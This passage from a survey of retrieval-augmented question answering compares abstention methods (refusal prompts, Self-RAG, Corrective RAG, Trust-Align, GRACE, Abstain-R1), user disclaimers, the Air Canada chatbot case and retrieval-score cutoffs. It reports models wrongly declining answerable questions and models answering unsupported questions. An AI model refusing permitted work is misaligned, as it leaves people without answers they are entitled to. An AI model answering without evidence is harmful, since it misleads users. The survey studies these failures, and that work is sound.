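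The method works with any answering model without changing its weights, and the designer can move the cutoff without retraining. But the system has to generate an answer before deciding whether to give it, whereas a gate on retrieval scores saves compute by abstaining before generation. FLAMe also processes long text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any single chunk is, so it could miss an answer whose parts are in different chunks.

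Rashtchian and Juan suggest also using the label before generation, so that the system retrieves more text when the evidence is insufficient instead of abstaining.

### Prompts that permit abstention

The simplest option is to tell the answering model that it may decline. This needs no second model, but the result depends heavily on the model and the prompt's wording. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, used a prompt that permitted refusal and included two worked examples. Llama 3 8B answered 0.65% of a set of expert questions, and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B answered 90%. Neither rate suggests that the model checked the documents carefully.

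Newer models respond better to such prompts, but a change elsewhere in the prompt can undo the effect. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models three worked examples, one of them a refusal. With this prompt, DeepSeek-Chat declined to answer 76% of the HotpotQA questions for which the search had missed the evidence. When the researchers combined the examples with SuRe, a more elaborate prompting method, the rate dropped to 1%. They attribute the drop to SuRe's assumption that the retrieved passages are good enough to support an answer.

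An example of an abstention can help even a small model. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, put five examples in the prompt, one with an unanswerable question. Qwen2.5 3B then declined 59% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and wrongly declined 23% of answerable ones, up from 19%. Qwen2.5 7B, however, declined slightly fewer unanswerable questions with the examples than without them.

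### Checks during generation

Two well-known early systems made the check part of the answering process. In *Self-RAG* (October 2023), Asai, Wu and colleagues trained a model to write short markers between its sentences. The markers record whether the model should retrieve passages, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and how useful the response is on a scale from 1 to 5. They had GPT-4 label thousands of examples of each kind of marker and trained a critic model on the labels. The critic then inserted markers into a larger set of texts, and the answering model learned from those texts to write the markers itself.

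When Self-RAG retrieves, it writes a candidate sentence for each passage and ranks the candidates by

f = p(sentence) + w₁·s_rel + w₂·s_sup + w₃·s_use

The first term is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Each s is the probability of the best marker of its kind divided by the total probability of all markers of that kind. For example, s_rel is the probability of "relevant" divided by the combined probability of "relevant" and "irrelevant". A designer who cares most about support from the documents can raise w₂ without retraining the model.

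The formula ranks the candidates against each other, so it still selects the best of several poor candidates unless the designer adds a hard rule against unsupported sentences. When Song and colleagues ran the 7B version on 948 questions, it answered all of them, including 338 whose answers were not in the documents.

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, January 2024) describes a system that checks retrieved documents before generating an answer. A small evaluator model, with 0.77 billion parameters, scores each of about ten documents from −1 to 1. If at least one scores above an upper cutoff, the system keeps the documents and strips out irrelevant parts. If all score below a lower cutoff, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the documents and web results. The cutoffs for the PopQA question set were 0.59 and −0.99, according to *Open-Source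 Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026). The system therefore discarded the documents only if all of them scored almost at the bottom of the scale.

Corrective RAG never abstains either. Web search is a sensible fallback for public facts, but it is unlikely to find a figure that exists only in a company's private files. The evaluator was also trained to judge relevance rather than sufficiency, with passages from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject as positive examples. Yan and colleagues added the middle option after early tests showed that the system depended too much on the evaluator being right.

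### Training a model to abstain

A model can abstain less often after fine-tuning, even when the right response in some training examples is "I don't know". Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to 400 that had insufficient text. On MuSiQue, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. They had reported a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B in the first version of the paper, with abstentions falling from 53.6% to 38.8%. Perhaps the 1,600 ordinary answers influenced the models more than the 400 "I don't know" answers did. Later methods make abstention a larger part of the training signal.

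Trust-Align, a method from Song and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question and documents. If the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, the preferred response gives the supported claims with citations. Otherwise, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is an answer, even if that answer is true. To find realistic mistakes, the researchers ran a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. It made errors in 40,985 responses, including 13,067 answers to unanswerable questions and 8,786 refusals of answerable ones. The researchers took the worst half of these, about 19,000 pairs after selection, and trained on them with direct preference optimisation. This makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

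The table shows how this changed Llama 3 8B's results on three sets of questions, compared with FRONT, a training method that teaches a model to cite its sources but not to decline to answer.

| Question set | Answerable from the documents | Answered after FRONT | Answered after Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% | 56% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% | 22% |
| ELI5 | 21% | 100% | 16% |

A model can answer about the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones. Song and colleagues measure how well models choose with a score out of 100 that averages the accuracy of the decisions to answer and to refuse. On ASQA the score rose from 42 to 65, though many decisions were still wrong. On their overall measure, which also covers correctness and citations, the trained models beat the strongest competing method in 26 of 27 combinations of model family and question set. Correctness alone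 improved for only two of nine models on ASQA, partly because the trained models declined more answerable questions. Zhao and colleagues later found that models trained this way were too reluctant to answer.

**GRACE.** Zhao and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training favours those with the highest reward. They built their training questions so that half came with the supporting passages and half had those passages replaced by distracting ones. The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient. In the second case, it may add a best guess from its own knowledge. The reward is

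- 0 for a response in the wrong format;
- 0.5 for the right format but the wrong decision about sufficiency;
- 1.5 for correctly declaring the evidence insufficient;
- 1.5 + R_c for correctly using the evidence, where R_c measures how closely the quotation and answer match the reference.

The guess from the model's own knowledge earns nothing, whether right or wrong. GRACE's "abstention" is thus sometimes an answer with a warning attached.

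The reward also determines when the model should answer rather than decline. If the evidence suffices with probability q, the expected reward is 0.5 + q(1 + R_c) for using it and 0.5 + (1 − q) for declaring it insufficient. Using it is better when q is above 1 / (2 + R_c). If the model can expect an R_c of 0.6, it should answer whenever q exceeds about 38%. The scheme therefore favours answering, and more strongly on questions the model answers well.

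With Qwen3 4B on questions about scientific papers, GRACE raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly flagged from 42% to 75%. The share of answerable questions it answered correctly, as judged by another language model, fell from 79% to 74%. On HotpotQA, correct flagging rose from 61% to 66% and correct answers from 90% to 92%. Zhao and colleagues highlight a rise in exactly matching answers on HotpotQA, from 18% to 65%, but most of that is a change in wording, since the judged accuracy barely moved. They ran each experiment only once. The method also needs training data with the key evidence marked, which many organisations won't have for their own documents.

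**Abstain-R1.** Liang and colleagues also use reinforcement learning, but want the model to explain what is missing. They don't train it on retrieval, but on questions that lack a needed fact or contain a contradiction, many of them mathematical. One question requires the value of x² + y but doesn't define y, so a good response declines to answer and points this out. A second model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. The table gives the rewards, to which the researchers add 1 point for correct formatting.

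| Response | Question is answerable | Question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model would get an answerable question right 60% of the time. Under these rewards, it should decline only if the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 62% when it can explain what is missing, or 84% when it can't. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, guessing earns a higher reward than abstaining. The scheme teaches a model to recognise defective questions, which is related to noticing insufficient passages, but it discourages the model from abstaining when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

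The trained model, a version of Qwen2.5 3B, declined 68% of unanswerable questions in Liang and colleagues' test, up from 9%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52%. The Qwen model gave the right explanation for 55% of all unanswerable questions, up from under 1%. When trained without the penalty for declining answerable questions, it declined 82% of unanswerable questions but also 36% of answerable ones, compared with 20% with the penalty.

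After abstention training, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, which Liang and colleagues present as evidence that the training preserves performance. But a model trained without the unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, though it declined only 4% of unanswerable questions. Compared with that model, the one trained to abstain was about ten points less accurate on answerable questions.

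## The case for answering with a warning

Score cutoffs and sufficiency checks block some correct answers along with the wrong ones. A designer who thinks they block too many correct answers can instead have the system answer every question with a disclaimer.

### Why answer from thin evidence

Joren and colleagues' tests showed that an answer from thin evidence is often right. The reader also knows things that the system does not. Someone who asks how much Green Fields raised may remember the rough figure, and will know whether they need the number for a conversation or an audit. Checking a specific claim is usually easier than finding the fact from scratch, and "I don't know" gives the reader no name, date or document to start from.

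People who get no answer may also turn to a worse source. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes GOV.UK Chat, run by the UK's Government Digital Service, as a conversational RAG system. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the service reports 90% accuracy, and higher scores on government-related questions than widely used consumer assistants. If GOV.UK Chat declines a question about childcare and the parent asks one of those assistants instead, the parent may be more likely to get a wrong answer. GOV.UK Chat declines questions outside government guidance, but the service treats unanswered questions within that scope as a fault to reduce, and the system now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

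Finally, a warning takes little work to add. In *Disclaimer* (2026), a ticket in Mozilla's bug tracker, ngrato requests little more than the wording of a line such as "Assistant can make mistakes". A designer can add such a line without labelled questions, a second model or any change to the search. If the warning works, however, people may use the product less. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT, suggests that companies may drop disclaimers because people then worry less about errors and use the product more.

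### The forms a disclaimer takes

The simplest warning is a fixed line under the chat box. ChatGPT had one in 2023, warning that it "may produce inaccurate information". In *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (2023), Willison argued that one sentence in a footer could not prepare people for the many ways ChatGPT misleads them, such as insisting on a falsehood and inventing reasons for it.

A disclaimer added to each answer is harder to overlook, because it is part of the text the user came to read. It typically says that the system is an AI and cannot diagnose illness. When the model writes the disclaimer itself, it could in principle include it more often in risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) looked for this pattern in answers about ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer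 had almost no linear relation to the share that were potentially harmful. Ten cases are few, but they give no reason to treat a disclaimer as a sign that an answer is risky.

A notice shown before first use can explain more than a one-line warning can. According to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), new users see three screens, one of which says that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers against the linked sources.

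A professional disclaimer, such as "not medical advice", describes the status of an answer rather than its accuracy, so it would be just as true of a system that never erred. The notice for a chatbot hosted by the Technical University of Munich says that it gives no legal, medical or financial advice and that its operators are not responsible for what people do with its responses. The notice also encourages users to verify the information, which is the only part that could help them catch an error.

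Any of these can fail if it is badly placed. Google says that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* (2026), found no disclaimer where users first see medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner's version of the article, the disclaimer appears after the user clicks "Show more", below all the additional text and in smaller, lighter type.

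### From notice to action

Pataranutaporn told Gregory that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to read more critically. For that to prevent harm, several things have to happen in turn. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate skepticism, verification and reliance, and distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. With noticing added at the start, the chain has five links:

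1. The user notices the warning.
2. The user doubts the answer on the screen.
3. The user tries to check it.
4. The check reveals the error.
5. The user acts differently as a result.

Let p₁ to p₅ be the chance of each step, given that the previous ones have happened. The share of wrong answers that a disclaimer neutralises is then

r = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If every step succeeds 80% of the time, r is only 33%, and it can never exceed the lowest of the five success rates. In the toy set of 100 questions, an r of 33% means users would catch 10 or 11 of the 32 wrong answers. The imperfect gate left 15 wrong answers in place. To match it, a disclaimer would need an r of 53%, or about 88% success at every step. Users would also still receive the 8 correct answers that the gate blocked, provided that the warning did not lead them to reject those too.

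The Government Digital Service had to work hard to get people to read and understand its chatbot's warning. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that a warning on the start page was not effective enough, and neither was a separate page headed "before you start". The team then switched to timed messages inside the chat, so that people could read each one before the next appeared, and added a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could contain inaccurate information. This was much higher than in earlier tests, although the question was slightly different in those tests. About a fifth of participants still did not understand the main point of a carefully tested warning.

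Some users held beliefs that would break the chain at a later step. Some thought answers would be wrong only if they had asked badly, and others thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. The second belief is a particular hazard of retrieval, since users can extend their trust in a collection to whatever the model writes from it. A third group expected to spot any inaccuracy themselves, which would leave them little reason to check. Publicity can reinforce such beliefs. In its press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government promises "clear, reliable answers instantly", while in *About GOV.UK Chat* it tells the same public to double-check them. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such marketing can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is meant to raise.

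How well users can check an answer depends on the sources they have. GOV.UK Chat links to the pages it used, which should let a careful reader catch where the answer misstates them. But if the search missed the right page, the links lead to the wrong ones, which may appear to confirm the answer. Omissions are also hard to catch, because an incomplete answer can agree with its source. The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers often cover only part of the question.

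### Why repetition weakens a warning

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Users can habituate to a fixed disclaimer because most of the answers it accompanies are right. If answers are 90% accurate and errors are independent, a new user has a 59% chance of getting five accurate answers in a row at the start. When users miss an error, they take the answer to be accurate, so the warning seems to be a false alarm even more often than it is.

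A user who stops checking may also be acting sensibly. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds the error if there is one. If 10% of answers are wrong, checking saves time on average only when an uncaught error would waste more than 20 minutes. If 2% are wrong, the threshold rises to 100 minutes. As a system improves, users therefore have less reason to follow a disclaimer's advice to check every answer, though each remaining error does as much harm as before. The disclaimer can't help them choose which answers to check, because it is the same under all of them.

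Habituation matters more when people use the system often. In GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, an average of just over two each, which is probably too few to get used to a warning. An employee who consults a document assistant 20 times a day is more likely to get used to it. Showing a notice only before first use avoids daily repetition, but the employee may have forgotten it by the time the assistant gives a wrong answer.

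### The decline of medical disclaimers

The most widely reported figures on company practice come from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They asked every model 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines, repeating each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

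The years refer to when the models were released. Sharma and colleagues collected all the answers between February and April 2025, so they compared generations of models and did not track what users saw over time. The only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included disclaimers in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about the safety of medicines. One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also accounts for most of the 2024 average, with a rate of 57.2%. The 2025 rates vary less. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

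Sharma and colleagues defined disclaimers narrowly. They counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and that its response is no substitute for professional advice, and searched for phrases such as "I am an AI". They did not count advice to consult a doctor. They also used the models through APIs, so their figures leave out any fixed disclaimer that a company's app displays.

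For medical images, the reported disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second number is hard to reconcile with the reported rates for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even if the other three 2025 models gave none, the average across all four would be about 10%.

Warnings appear far more common if the definition includes advice to see a professional. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real patient queries about undiagnosed symptoms in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' test, told patients outright to see a professional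 in 89% of its answers. The two sets of questions are not equivalent, because the patients' queries described symptoms that often warranted a visit. The answers were also rated by GPT-4o, which had only moderate to substantial agreement with doctors. But the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap, since an answer can advise the user to see a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI and might therefore be wrong, or mention this without advising a visit.

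Later tests don't show disclaimers steadily disappearing. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on low back pain and found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to text questions, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For questions with images, the overall rate was 28%, and those two models gave none. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found none in the answers of a late-2024 version of GPT-4o about mammograms. The rates vary too much with the task, the prompt and the version to give a single figure for how often AI systems warn patients.

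Companies still describe such warnings as part of their approach. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT may sound confident when it is wrong and encourages users to verify important information, but users have to open the page to read this.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

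Companies also have a legal motive to warn, since a customer who was told to check an answer may find it harder to blame the company if it is wrong. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows why companies can't count on that protection.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. The reply linked to the page with the correct rule, but Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two tickets for C$1,630.36. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the conversation covered applying later. A person can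 check one part of an answer and still miss an error in another.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

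The tribunal did not discuss a disclaimer, so its decision leaves open whether one would have helped. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was negligent, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. A prominent warning might have made the reliance look less reasonable, but it would not have shown that Air Canada took reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, which was a separate part of the claim. The airline also invoked the terms of its contract with passengers but failed to submit them, so the tribunal rejected that defence as unproven without deciding whether such terms could protect an airline.

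The law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, adds that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, but still advises companies to warn consumers of a system's limitations and to train it to give accurate results. The tribunal's reasoning supports the advice about accuracy more than the advice about warnings.

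## Whether a high retrieval score means the answer is there

A score cutoff can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones only if the answerable ones usually score higher. But a similarity score mostly reflects whether a passage and a question share a subject. As in the Green Fields case, a passage can be on the right subject but lack the fact the user wants, or contain the fact but be mainly about something else.

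### How a score and an answer come apart

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, a second gives his birth year as 1969, and a third mentions an award the film won in 2019. Suppose the passages score 0.82, 0.66 and 0.74 respectively (these scores are invented), with the second scoring lowest because it doesn't mention the film. A cutoff of 0.70 would drop the only passage that contains the birth year.

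Deleting the second passage removes the birth year and makes the question unanswerable, but the best score is still 0.82, so the gate lets the question through. Changing "when" to "where" also makes the question unanswerable, because no passage gives a birthplace, but replacing one word probably moves the question's vector very little.

A passage can also score low even though it contains the answer. *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models in the Nuclear Industry* (2025) reports that some questions a model had written from passages of technical text scored below 0.80 against their own passage because they concerned only a small part of it. For example, a question about circuit-breaker components might score low against a passage mostly about other parts of an electrical system. A cutoff of 0.80 could block such a question even though the search had found the right passage.

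### How much the scores overlap

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, measured the overlap with 300 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. A hundred questions were answerable from their collection of 950 passages from 28 articles. Another hundred were on-topic questions that people had written to look answerable from a passage that didn't contain the answer, and the last hundred were about seven articles they had left out of the collection. They set the cutoff, about 0.50, to keep at least 90% of answerable questions.

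The table includes the AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A value of 1 means the score separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

| Questions | Mean best score | Standard deviation | AUROC against answerable questions | Blocked by the gate |
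|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 0.07 | – | 9% |
| On topic but unanswerable | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 28% |
| About the seven missing articles | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 88% |

The means and standard deviations nearly account for the AUROC figures. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for answerable questions, μ₂ and σ₂ are those for unanswerable ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.97 for the missing articles and 0.65 for the on-topic questions. A gap of 0.04 between the means is only about half a standard deviation, so any cutoff that stops most of the on-topic unanswerable questions also blocks many answerable ones.

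The true separation may be a little better than 0.68, because the researchers did not check whether any of the other 949 passages answered an "unanswerable" question. Letting such a question through would be correct.

### Tuning a gate on the Harry Potter novels

Mohammadian and Nemati tried to find a good cutoff by adjusting it in steps. Their Harry Potter system used a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, to write the answers. The table shows how many of the 100 questions about the books each cutoff let through, and how many of the other 75 it blocked. Those 75 were the 50 general-knowledge questions and the 25 on adjacent topics such as the films.

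| Setting | Book questions let through (of 100) | Other questions blocked (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 38 | 71 |
| Second | 55 | 68 |
| Third | 67 | 59 |
| Loosest | 82 | 49 |

At the loosest setting, the gate blocked 43 of the 50 general-knowledge questions but only 6 of the 25 adjacent ones (24%). It mistakenly blocked nearly as large a share of the book questions, 18 of 100. The model was weak, and human raters judged that it answered only 17 of the 100 book questions correctly. If the blocked questions were as hard as the others, only about four of the 18 were false abstentions in the strict sense, meaning that the model would have answered them correctly.

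Mohammadian and Nemati conclude that tuning a cutoff only chooses a point on a trade-off, and that a system also needs an explicit check on whether the evidence is sufficient. Their results for the adjacent questions support this, but one earlier result is evidence against it. Before any tuning, with a cutoff of 0.85, the gate let through 96% of book questions and blocked all the general-knowledge questions and 84% of the adjacent ones. The gate then began to behave differently, although the only recorded changes were to how the model wrote its answers. The researchers suspect that the passage index was rebuilt without being recorded, but could not confirm it. Either the first measurement was faulty or a gate on the same novels once worked far better than the tuned versions, so the study can't establish that no cutoff would be enough on its own.

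### What changes between 0.50 and 0.95

Dimitrova's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation Framework of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reports the largest of these experiments on cutoffs. It tested ten cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95 with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 369 questions about agriculture and 426 about biodiversity. The table gives the cutoff at which each model's answers scored highest and the improvement over using no cutoff.

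| Model | Best cutoff, agriculture | Best cutoff, biodiversity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.95 (+4.6%) | 0.80 (+13.3%) |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.95 (+1.3%) | 0.80 (+7.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 (+1.6%) | 0.85 (+2.1%) |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 0.90 (+1.0%) | 0.55 (+8.5%) |

These gains are in a composite score that combines nine text measures, including word overlap with a reference answer, fluency and predictability. The score doesn't measure how many wrong answers a cutoff prevented or how many right ones it blocked. Picking the best of ten cutoffs after seeing the results also exaggerates the gains. For Llama on biodiversity, only one cutoff gave a statistically significant improvement, while five made the answers significantly worse.

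The models used the same passages and embeddings but had different best cutoffs, so a cutoff that suits one answering model may not suit another. The difference between the two subjects is harder to interpret because, as Dimitrova notes, the computers, the amount of text the models could receive and the model that wrote the questions also changed between the experiments.

### Scores against checks on the evidence

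Chen and colleagues compared methods that score relevance with methods that judge sufficiency. They built pairs in which one set of passages was enough to answer its question and the other was not, either by removing or replacing a needed passage or by changing the question. A method's result is the share of pairs in which it scored the sufficient side higher, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. A second test used passages that two real search methods had returned for the same question, where only one method had found all the needed passages.

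| Method | What it assesses | Constructed pairs | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPR | How well a passage predicts the question | 0.721 | 0.661 |
| Self-RAG's critic | Relevance of each passage | 0.746 | 0.674 |
| GPT-6 Luna with Joren and colleagues' prompt | Sufficiency | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| RINSE | Sufficiency | 0.837 | 0.813 |

Chen and colleagues' own method, RINSE, checks whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer a question by adding three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a likely answer, and whether a small language model's internal state resembles its state when the evidence suffices. The check takes 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

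The comparison did not include plain cosine similarity. The sufficiency prompt also needs a capable model, since it reached only 0.540 with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Even GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict on both sides of 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, so it was wrong about one side of each.

Ranking pairs is also easier than running a gate, which needs one cutoff for all questions. When the researchers put RINSE in front of 12 answering models, the models answered 51% of insufficient cases, down from 64%, and 78% of sufficient cases, down from 86%.

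In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) reached nearly the opposite result. For 14,514 questions about page images in eight fields, such as finance and physics, they tried to predict whether the top ten pages included one that fully answered the question. The best retrieval score alone had an AUROC of 0.593. A judge model that read the pages, Qwen3.5 35B, did little better at 0.649. A predictor trained on 24 features reached 0.856 without reading the pages. Most of the features describe the pattern of scores, such as the gap between the first and tenth, and a few describe the question, such as its length. The predictor took 2 milliseconds per question, while the judge took 6.3 seconds.

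Part of the judge's poor results may come from the labels. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) examined a common shortcut, which labels retrieved text as insufficient if it includes none of the documents marked as relevant in the test. Model judges found the answer in 28% of the texts labelled insufficient when the weakest of four search methods was used, and in 72% with the strongest. Under these faulty labels, a retrieval score looked like the best detector of sufficiency, although it involved no reading of the documents. Veselý and colleagues count every unmarked page as lacking the answer, so their test could mark the judge wrong for finding an answer that the labels missed.

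Both studies are still evidence against a cutoff on the best score. Chen and colleagues improve on relevance scores by reading the evidence, and Veselý and colleagues improve on the best score by using the whole pattern of scores.

### Why a cutoff does not carry over

Embedding models typically learn to score the right passage above the wrong ones, which doesn't give a score of 0.7 a fixed meaning. Dimitrova reports that some production systems use 0.7 as a default cutoff without systematic justification, and cites a banking case in which it gave some embedding models a false positive rate of up to 99%. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis' collection, scores for answerable questions had a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If those scores follow a bell curve, a 0.7 cutoff would instead wrongly reject about 92% of the answerable questions.

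Some search programs score results by distance rather than similarity, so a lower score is better. Mohammadian and Nemati call their 0.85 a similarity threshold, but they report in their conclusion that raising it let more book questions through, as raising a limit on distance would.

With some embedding models, the highest retrieval score is misleading at any cutoff. *The Magnitude Mirage* reports a test of 14 search models on BRIGHT, a set of questions for which finding the right document takes reasoning, with Qwen3.6 27B answering from the top five results. For three of the models, Qwen2, Nomic and Contriever, the highest score was worse than chance at predicting whether the answer was correct, so a cutoff based on it would have tended to block the better answers. For all 14 models, the gap between the first and 25th scores predicted correctness at least as well as the highest score did.

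A change of collection matters even when the embedding model stays the same. Across Veselý and colleagues' eight fields, the AUROC of the best score ranged from 0.497 to 0.644. Their trained predictor fell from 0.856 to 0.706 on fields that it had not seen in training. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) finds that the best type of score can change as well:

| Score | AUROC on SQuAD | AUROC on MS MARCO |
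|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Reranker trained on MS MARCO | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Answer-finding model trained on SQuAD | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Each trained model did best on the dataset it was trained on, so a designer who picks a reranker from published results may get the worst option for a different collection.

There is less evidence on how language affects retrieval scores. Veselý and colleagues also tested a collection of Czech nuclear regulations, where the best score had an AUROC of 0.552, but that collection differs from the other eight in subject and document type as well as language. A multilingual embedding model may well score a Czech question lower against an English passage than against the same passage in Czech. If so, a single cutoff would block more questions in one language than in the other.

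### Questions far outside the collection

Supporters of cutoffs can still want one as a first filter for questions on subjects the collection doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues found that such questions were much easier to catch on SQuAD than unanswerable questions written about the same passage. Counting the question's words that appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993, but the score fell to 0.573 for the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

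Working gates have blocked most off-topic questions, 88% in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis' test and 86% in Mohammadian and Nemati's. These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. The first used 100 questions about seven articles, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis warn that the result depends on which articles they left out. The second used 50 general-knowledge questions and one set of novels, and its records are incomplete. Dimitrova's much larger experiment did not measure how many off-topic questions a cutoff blocks.

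The Czech collection provides a counterexample. Veselý and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions on topics entirely absent from the regulations, and tested 100 of them. The highest retrieval score for each of these questions averaged 0.417, slightly above the 0.410 for answerable questions, and the AUROC was 0.489, so no cutoff on the highest score could have reliably separated the two groups. The trained predictor reached an AUROC of 0.934 because questions on absent topics tended to produce nearly equal scores across pages. The narrower claim is therefore more plausible for a gate that uses the pattern of scores than for one that uses only the highest.

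A gate may also block questions that the model would have declined anyway. The three models Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested declined 91–99% of questions about the missing articles without the gate and 99–100% with it. Adding the gate also reduced correct answers from the largest model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 75 to 68 out of 100. The gate still saved time, since that model took a median of 50 seconds per answer on the small test computer. A gate helps more when the model rarely declines. In the Harry Potter system, the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered all seven general-knowledge questions that got past the gate.

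The benefit also depends on which unanswerable questions people ask. In the earlier set of 100 questions, 20 are unanswerable. At Feretzakis and Papaspyridis' blocking rates, the gate stops about 15 of those 20 if 15 are far outside the collection and 5 are on topic, and about 9 if the proportions are reversed. In both cases it also blocks about 7 of the 80 answerable questions. People who consult a staff handbook or a contract archive mostly know what it covers, so their unanswerable questions are probably closer to the second mix.

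## Whether models abstain at the right times

A cutoff on retrieval scores stops only a minority of unanswerable questions that are on topic, so the answering model has to decline the rest. It can err by answering without support or by declining a question it would have answered correctly. In recent tests with retrieval, models failed to abstain on from under 3% to 87% of unanswerable questions. The rate varies with the model, the prompt, and what each benchmark counts as abstaining.

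### Questions about things too new for the collection

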